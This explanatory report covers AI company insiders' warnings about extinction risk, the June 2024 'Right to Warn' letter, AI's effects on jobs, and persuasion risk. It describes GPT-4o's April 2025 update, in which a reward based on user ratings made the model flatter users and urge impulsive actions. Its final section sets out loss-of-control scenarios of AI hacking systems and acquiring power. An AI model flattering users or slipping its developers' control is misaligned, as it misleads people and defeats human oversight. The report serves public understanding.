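# Warnings by AI company employees about catastrophic and extinction risk, and the claim that their employers put profit before oversight

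## Who has warned, what they said, and the argument of the June 2024 letter

Since 2023, people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly warned that their technology could do great harm and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Most of these warnings come from insiders, meaning current or former employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many insiders also complain that their employers have a financial incentive to keep outsiders from checking their work, and that they hold information about the dangers that the public does not have. The best-known statement of both the warning and the complaint is an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024).

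### The companies and the vocabulary

Most of the people who have issued warnings work or worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI, in San Francisco, began as a nonprofit research laboratory and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, its for-profit arm was valued at $90 billion, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. They told Vox, in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, that they wanted a company that put safety first. Google DeepMind is Google's central AI laboratory. The chief executives are Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models, and some of its staff have joined the later warnings.

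Insiders warn of harms that differ greatly in size. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, though some laws set their own thresholds for the term. Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die. Insiders who fear extinction mostly expect it to come through loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that acts against their wishes.

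How likely that is depends heavily on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It also depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, with little human involvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the combination troubles researchers more than either alone. Each generation of systems could build the next faster than people could unaided, and a flaw in a system's goals might stay hidden until the system had more power and freedom to act.

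In the complaint about the companies, oversight means the power of people outside a company's management to inspect, question or stop what it does. An undisclosed danger is a risk or incident that a company knows about but has not reported to regulators or the public. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published rules for testing its models and responding to given levels of danger. Managers write and apply these frameworks, so publishing one does not by itself amount to oversight.

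### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google that month and said he did so to speak more freely. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta had signed.

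Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, said in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that a longer list of remedies would have diluted the message. Because the statement was short, people who disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do about them could still sign it. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including the heads of the three companies. But the statement gives no probability, doesn't explain how extinction would come about and asks nothing of any company, so a chief executive could sign it without changing anything. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading laboratories. Sceptics argued that the technology was too immature to threaten humanity and that biased and incorrect answers were the more pressing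 problem.

The warnings that followed came mostly from employees, and several were aimed at the companies themselves:

- May 2024: Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on the risks of very powerful models, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as the New York Times recounted in a story that the NZ Herald reprinted.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn".
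- July 2024: The Washington Post revealed a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's employment and severance agreements were illegal and could penalise staff for going to federal regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News.
- June 2025: Axios counted at least ten people, some of them senior managers, who had left leading AI companies over such fears, a tally that the Russian-language outlet Holod relayed in *СМИ* (2025).
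- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan describes as a request for US government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary.
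- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.
- 24 November 2026: Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

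This list includes people who spoke up and leaves out those who saw no reason to. Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, an account of the February 2026 departures, that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without great damage to society.

### Five acts that press reports often merge

Journalists tend to call these warnings whistleblowing. The New York Times opened its story on the June 2024 letter by describing insiders as "blowing the whistle". Platformer used "whistleblowers" in the headline of an article about how little those insiders had revealed. The label leads readers to expect hidden facts, but many of the warnings don't contain any.

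A public warning is an insider's open statement that the technology or the company's conduct is dangerous, whether or not it reveals new facts. For example, Hieu Pham posted in February 2026, under his own name and while still employed at OpenAI, about finally feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing". The post, which Axios quoted, described only how he felt.

Whistleblowing is a narrower term that means disclosing specific non-public facts about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on them, such as a regulator, a legislator or a company's board. The July 2024 complaint fits this definition well because insiders pointed to particular contract terms and alleged that they broke the law, and senators then demanded answers from OpenAI. This clearest case of whistleblowing in the sequence concerned employment contracts, not the behaviour of an AI model. A contract can break an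 existing law, but in 2024 no regulation covered many of the dangers that worry insiders.

In an anonymous leak, an insider gives inside information to a journalist, who withholds the insider's name. The November 2026 report by Mills relies on such sources. A leak can include details that a signed statement leaves out, but readers cannot tell how close each source was to the events, or whether two dozen sources had separate knowledge or had all heard the same talk. Six people signed the June 2024 letter anonymously, but that did not make it a leak, because the text revealed no secrets.

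Someone who writes a resignation statement has given up a salary, and sometimes much more, which is a reason to think they are sincere. But confidentiality duties usually outlast the job, so they may still be unable to describe the events that led them to resign.

A petition is a request that many people sign. It shows how many signers share a view, but its wording has to be acceptable to all of them. A petition isn't always a protest against management. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed "Pacing the Frontier", as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

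One text can belong to several of these categories. Leike's posts were a resignation statement and a public warning, and the June 2024 letter is a public warning in the form of a petition. A text is most useful as evidence if it also contains whistleblowing, meaning a specific fact that somebody could check and act on.

Sharma's letter of 9 February 2026 is a resignation statement, not whistleblowing, though it is a hard case. He ran a safety research team at Anthropic, so he was well placed to know of any failings there. He warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur reports that he did not specify why he was leaving. A sympathetic reader could take "seen" as testimony that people at the company had fallen short of their own principles more than once. But Sharma named no decision, model,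 test or date in that sentence, and "our" might mean his team, the company or people in general. A regulator could not open an inquiry based on it, and Anthropic could not rebut it.

Even without a document, the letter would have been a disclosure if it had given one dated example from memory, such as a test that managers cut short. Coxon's post comes a little closer. He reported that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they soften for the press, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But he was describing other people's beliefs about the future, not an incident that a company had concealed.

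### The letter of June 2024

Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to give his name. Of the six anonymous signatories, four still worked at OpenAI and two had left. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that current OpenAI staff withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Three well-known AI researchers outside the companies endorsed the letter: Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

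The signatories begin by affirming that AI could bring unprecedented benefits. Their reasoning then rests on six premises:

1. The risks are serious. They run from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. The signatories cite AI companies, governments and other experts who have said as much. One citation, as TIME noted, leads to a March 2023 statement in which Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be dire" if a system far more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflict with human interests.
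2. AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. This is a claim about motive, and the signatories describe no occasion on which a company acted on it.
3. Special corporate structures do not cure the problem. The letter names no company here, but OpenAI, a business under a nonprofit parent, was an obvious example.
4. The companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. They had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer it.
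5. Employees are among the few people who could hold the companies to account, for as long as governments do not oversee them effectively. Broad confidentiality agreements and the fear of retaliation keep those employees quiet.
6. Ordinary whistleblower law does not fill the gap, because it concentrates on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, made the same point to the New York Times.

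Hilton used an example to show how the premises work together, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has promised to assess its models for danger in its Preparedness Framework, which Hilton thought thorough, but the company is also under great commercial pressure. If managers gave the testing team too little time to do the work properly, the public would have no good way of finding out. An employee who noticed could complain only to the company that set the deadline, perhaps without an anonymous channel, since the matter is not criminal. Confidentiality agreements would forbid the employee to tell anyone else. A rushed test may break no law, so a statute that protects people who report crimes would not protect the employee.

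The signatories propose four principles for companies to adopt voluntarily. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids a person to criticise it) that covers criticism about risk. Nor would it punish such criticism through an employee's vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights the employee has already earned. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI's exit paperwork had linked vested equity to a non-disparagement agreement. Under the second principle, a company would provide a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, it would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets. Under the fourth, it would not retaliate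 against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

In making this last request, the signatories accept that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they want employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

### What the letter leaves out, and how people replied

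The letter discloses no specific hidden danger. It describes no incident, test result or model behaviour, and it names no company except in the signatories' affiliations. The signatories do not call for a halt or slowdown in development, and they write that they are hopeful that society can reduce the risks adequately. They also give no probability of extinction. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity appeared in the New York Times story, and he gave it only on his own behalf. He also made one specific complaint to the newspaper, that Microsoft's Bing search engine had been tested in India without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this at the time.

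Platformer found the charges thin and offered the signatories' explanation that their contracts forbade them to say more. That may be right, but a reader cannot confirm it from the letter, because people who are forbidden to speak and people who have nothing to reveal would write the same kind of general letter. At least one signatory, Nanda, wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AI of human level or beyond must earn public trust, and to make clear that the letter's demands were not only about OpenAI. The letter is therefore weak evidence that any company was hiding a danger in June 2024, but better evidence that some insiders thought employees would have no safe way to report one.

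OpenAI's first reply did not address the four principles. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

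The hotline only partly met the request for an anonymous process. According to OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, the line began in April 2024, two months before the letter. The policy says that the company's own compliance, legal, employee-relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may go to the board's audit committee. The signatories had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, and for anonymity that employees could verify. Both sides wanted to protect trade secrets, so they were closer on that issue than the publicity suggested.

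Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected more fully, in posts that thezvi also reproduced. He accepted that whistleblower protections must exist in some form, but he opposed protecting the publication of confidential information, which he thought would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged right. He argued that some of a frontier AI company's secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later expose what they heard. He also argued that the protection was unnecessary because employees had always been free to discuss extinction risk in public as long as they kept company secrets. Amanda Askell of Anthropic doubted that product teams would exclude safety staff. She wrote that colleagues had asked for her ethical concerns before launches, even though they knew she might delay the launch.

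Achiam overstated what the signatories asked for, since they would require employees to use an adequate internal process first. But the part of the letter he attacked does not define an adequate process or a failed one, and where no process exists, the employee's own judgement is almost the only limit. The signatories said that no such process existed when they wrote the letter. thezvi, who was broadly sympathetic, concluded that the first three principles should be uncontroversial and that the fourth went too far.

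### What follows if a premise fails

The six premises do different jobs, so a successful attack on one leaves part of the case standing.

| If this is false | What no longer follows | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are serious | Protection for publishing confidential information, which only a grave danger could justify | Freedom to criticise an employer, as a matter of fairness |
| Companies have strong incentives to avoid oversight | The suspicion that a company's silence serves its profits | The need for reporting channels, since well-meaning managers also miss dangers |
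| Special corporate structures do not cure this | The need to go past the board, at a company where the structure works | The whole argument, at companies without such a structure |
| Companies hold non-public information and have weak duties to share it | The special value of employees as a source of facts | Freedom to criticise on the basis of public facts |
| Employees could hold companies to account but cannot speak | The claim that the four principles would improve accountability | The complaint about weak oversight, which would then call for a different remedy |
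| Whistleblower law covers only illegal acts | Much of the need for voluntary promises from companies | The complaint about incentives and secrecy |

The claim that the risks are serious covers a wide range of harms, so someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still worry about manipulation or inequality. Most of the argument holds for that person. Hilton said he did not think the issues were specific to any one kind of risk, and he hoped for support from researchers who study present-day harms. The case for exposing company secrets is weaker if extinction is unlikely, because the possible benefit is smaller and the harm from disclosure is the same.

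The promises are largely unnecessary if Achiam was right that staff could already speak freely about the risks, and useless if staff can speak but know little of importance or nobody with power listens to them. In either case, the companies might still be escaping oversight, and inspectors or regulators would have to provide it instead of employees.

The letter's premises are separate, so evidence about one does not settle the others. A company that cancels its non-disparagement agreements removes one obstacle to speech, but this does not show that its incentives are sound or that it shares what it knows. Proof that a company put a product ahead of safety work would support the premise about incentives, but it would not show that the company had concealed a danger.

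The signatories give employees this role only "so long as there is no effective government oversight". If a public body could inspect the companies and compel answers, employees would no longer have to stand in for it, even if every other premise remained true. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he wanted a transparent, democratically accountable arrangement of that kind instead of a few private companies racing one another in secret.

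## Inequality, manipulation and misinformation

Two of the dangers named in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, entrenched inequality and "manipulation and misinformation", could happen even if every AI system does what its owner wants. The letter doesn't explain how either would happen or give evidence for it, but insiders who spoke later, labour economists and the companies' own documents provide some explanation and evidence.

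### Two routes to entrenched inequality

Entrenching an inequality means making it harder to undo. AI could do this through work or through ownership, and each possibility needs its own evidence.

AI can increase inequality through its effects on work. An employer that installs a system to do part of a job needs fewer hours of labour for the same output. If the lower cost attracts enough new customers, the employer may end up hiring more people. If it doesn't, hiring falls, more applicants compete for each remaining vacancy, and a worker's threat to leave becomes less effective. People who keep their jobs can lose bargaining power this way even if unemployment barely changes.

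Ownership of AI can bring political influence when money that employers used to pay in wages goes to the companies that own the models and data centres. Their owners can spend part of it on politics, and a government that depends on a few companies for its revenue has reason to please them. Even if many people lose their jobs, taxes or wide share ownership could prevent this by spreading the gains. Owners could also gain this influence without any job losses. Some AI wealth already reaches politics. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the top backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that treats most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation. This doesn't show that the fund's spending has changed any law.

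Unequal access to AI could make either problem worse. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, noted that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, she proposed a surcharge on businesses that use AI for valuable work that employees once did. The money would subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else.

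### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed US figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford researchers used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how far a large language model could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups, or quintiles. They compared headcounts with those of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

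| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed quintile | about +4% |
| Aged 35–40, all occupations | about +11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | about −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | about +10% |

The study's headline number, a 19 per cent gap, comes from the last two rows. Employment of young workers is 0.89 of its old level in the exposed occupations and 1.10 in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives about 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as much as in the others. The gap was 15 per cent in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

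The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist a worker. Young people may be more affected because language models are good at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, and worse at the unwritten knowledge that comes with experience. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way, so these data show little of the predicted fall in bargaining power, although base pay leaves out applicants who were not hired.

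It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They also report three findings that weaken their case: some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI.

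Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to the Stanford policy institute SIEPR. Results have varied among studies using other data and methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the main difficulty in all of them is separating the effect of AI from other changes in the economy.

These data support the claim that beginners in occupations exposed to AI are finding it harder to get hired in some countries, and AI is a plausible part of the reason. The data do not support the larger fear of mass unemployment, and Axios reported in February 2026 that most people at the AI companies did not expect big job losses. Headcounts also cannot settle the question of ownership, which would need evidence on profits, shareholdings and political influence.

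### The allegation that OpenAI held back economic findings

AI companies can see how people use their models at work, and outsiders depend on the companies to publish that information. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could distinguish uses of AI that replace workers from uses that assist them only because Anthropic releases data on the tasks people bring to Claude. A company could distort the debate about jobs by publishing only the flattering part of such data, even if everything it published was accurate.

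Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on a report in WIRED. Landymore, writing for Futurism, reports that four unnamed people told WIRED that at least two members of the economics research team had quit over the issue. They also said that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative results, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace.

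The team's reporting lines make the complaint somewhat plausible. The team works under OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. Gizmodo noted that under Chatterji, the team published an estimate that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Cunningham's complaint is more specific than most resignation statements because it concerns a named team and its relations with management, but the press accounts identify no particular paper that OpenAI blocked. Managers also have an innocent reason to review research about jobs strictly, since legislators and investors react to anything OpenAI publishes on the subject. Miles Brundage, who led policy research and left in 2024, complained that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on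 the topics he cared about. His description is consistent with both strict review and suppression. Suppression would stop mainly unwelcome findings, while strict review would delay welcome ones as well, so an outsider would need to see the drafts OpenAI never released to tell which occurred.

### How training on approval can reward flattery

Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement, for instance by exploiting loneliness or hiding a motive. A propagandist can use an AI system to manipulate others. A company can also build a product that manipulates its own users, even unintentionally.

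The second possibility follows from how companies train chatbots. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, developers start with a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users liked it.

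The weight given to each signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5. Over many rounds of training, the model then drifts towards flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the model needs no intent to deceive. Rewarding time spent in the app could have a similar effect, because people may return more often to a chatbot they depend on.

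In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, praise users too readily, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

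OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. Managers trusted the user trial over the testers and released the update, and OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats these admissions as signs that the company released the update too early.

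OpenAI had used evidence of user approval both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the fault. The episode is good evidence for the mechanism, since the company that ran the training described it. It is weaker evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, published an account of its mistakes, and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

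### Hitzig's resignation over advertising

Hitzig argued that advertising would create a lasting temptation to do deliberately what had happened here by accident. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models and on early safety policies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she resigned on 9 February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Two years earlier, Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*.

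Hitzig accepted that advertising could pay for wide access and did not object to it in principle, but she worried about what users had told ChatGPT. They have confided medical fears, relationship troubles and beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive. In the essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate people "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

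OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what the model writes. Hitzig expected the first version to honour those promises but doubted that later ones would, because the company would by then depend on the revenue. She pointed to Facebook, which dropped early commitments on privacy and user votes. She also cited reports that OpenAI already tuned ChatGPT to raise daily use, probably by making it more flattering.

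Her essay is a prediction about incentives from someone who had worked on pricing. It contains no internal documents or previously undisclosed incidents, and it relies on reports by others on the question of tuning for daily use. The prediction can at least be tested, because OpenAI's promises are public. She proposed a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, so that the remedy would not depend on the company's goodwill. She also suggested placing users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

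### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion on 15 April 2025 and did not add it to the new list of research categories, which covers dangers that the company thinks need more study.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a risk:

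- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow how close a model is to enabling that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing to prevent it once it was under way.

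In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and that many of them need solutions across society. It said it would instead handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Experts disagreed about the change. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a safety researcher at another organisation called it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be most dangerous to children,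 people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had considered the persuasion category one of the best features of the first version, and one that other laboratories lacked.

The defence works better for propaganda than for flattery. Investigators can look for a coordinated campaign after a model's release and close the accounts behind it. But terms of use restrict customers, and customers had done nothing wrong in the GPT-4o episode, which came ten days after the change. The old category might not have covered the model's flattery either, since it concerned political persuasion more than everyday agreeableness.

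Regulation has since brought the subject back. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that a company must always consider, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European code and a Californian law, which includes manipulation but treats it thinly. OpenAI sets three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It still prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand.

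Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. If a model reaches it, the company reviews the safety case before an external launch. Anthropic has no manipulation threshold in its main safety policy but assesses the risk under a separate compliance framework. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists job loss or concentrated ownership among the risks these frameworks cover.

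### Misinformation by accident and by design

A language model can produce false statements without anyone intending it, an error developers call hallucination. It composes text that is likely to follow from what came before, and likely text may be untrue. Users have little warning because wrong answers are as fluent as right ones. Until the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It then promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to hold back a model.

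In a deliberate campaign, people use AI to spread claims they know to be false or misleading. AI lowers the cost of each message, lets the campaigner tailor it to the reader and, unlike a leaflet or mass email, can answer objections in conversation. More accurate models would make fewer accidental errors but would not stop such a campaign. They might even help it, since a well-informed model can supply facts that are true but one-sided.

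Researchers at Cornell University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories, according to Goldman and Kahn. The chatbots in that experiment moved people toward the truth, but similar conversations might also persuade people of false claims.

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that it has decided an election. To decide one, AI-generated material would have to reach enough persuadable voters, change their views and keep them changed until polling day, in a contest close enough for those votes to matter. A study in which a conversation changes someone's mind tests only part of this. OpenAI reports that it finds and disrupts influence operations that use its products, so people are trying, but an attempt may reach almost nobody. Shyam Krishna, who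 researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue".

### Whether these harms are catastrophic

None of the damage described so far is catastrophic, but a catastrophic risk is a matter of what could happen.

Inequality could in principle qualify as a catastrophic harm. If a million people lost jobs that paid $50,000 a year and found no others, they would lose $200 billion in wages over four years. Some of that money would become profit or lower prices, so not all of it would be economic damage. The losses would also build up too slowly to count as instantaneous under the criteria in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident", which fits an explosion or a cyberattack better than a decade of weak hiring.

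Manipulation comes closer to being a catastrophic risk, since one faulty update can reach every user at once. Among 500 million people, 50 deaths would be one in ten million. Hitzig mentioned psychiatrists' reports of "chatbot psychosis" and allegations that ChatGPT had reinforced some users' suicidal thoughts, so deaths on that scale are conceivable. It would be very hard to prove that the update had caused them, and such harm could pass a legal threshold without anyone noticing. Misinformation could lead to catastrophe through the later decisions of voters and governments, but this is the most speculative case of all.

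Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts from these nearer harms. Regulators and journalists have limited time, and a company may be more comfortable discussing a future superintelligence than its current advertising. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* praised Hitzig for describing something "real and imminent" the same week another departing researcher warned of an unnamed crisis. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion gives the objection some support. The company set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and persuasion fell below it.

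The usual reply is that nobody has to choose between present harms and extreme risks. Two dozen AI experts called in 2023 for governments to "address ongoing harms and anticipate emerging risks" together, according to Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*. The June 2024 letter also listed both, and the reporting channels it called for would serve an employee worried about flattery as well as one worried about extinction. The European code lists manipulation alongside loss of control. The reply is less convincing inside a company, where the same managers divide a fixed amount of staff and testing time between the two.

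## Loss of control and human extinction

Loss of control starts with an AI system that does not do what its owners want, whereas flattery and job losses can come from systems that work as intended. The June 2024 letter said loss of control could lead to human extinction but did not explain how. Insiders have since said much more about it, especially in September 2026, when several gave numerical estimates of the risk.

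### What three Anthropic researchers said

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge amount of data. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Nolan dates the announcement to Monday, but most other reports give Tuesday. The copy of one post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) is timestamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, when it was still the 8th in California.

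Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints most of the thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. He expected systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. He complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

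Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In a further post, which Financial Express (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the risk from present models is low. He was worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

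Hubinger's figure is therefore a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. Some reports also changed the period it covers. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the danger "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten.

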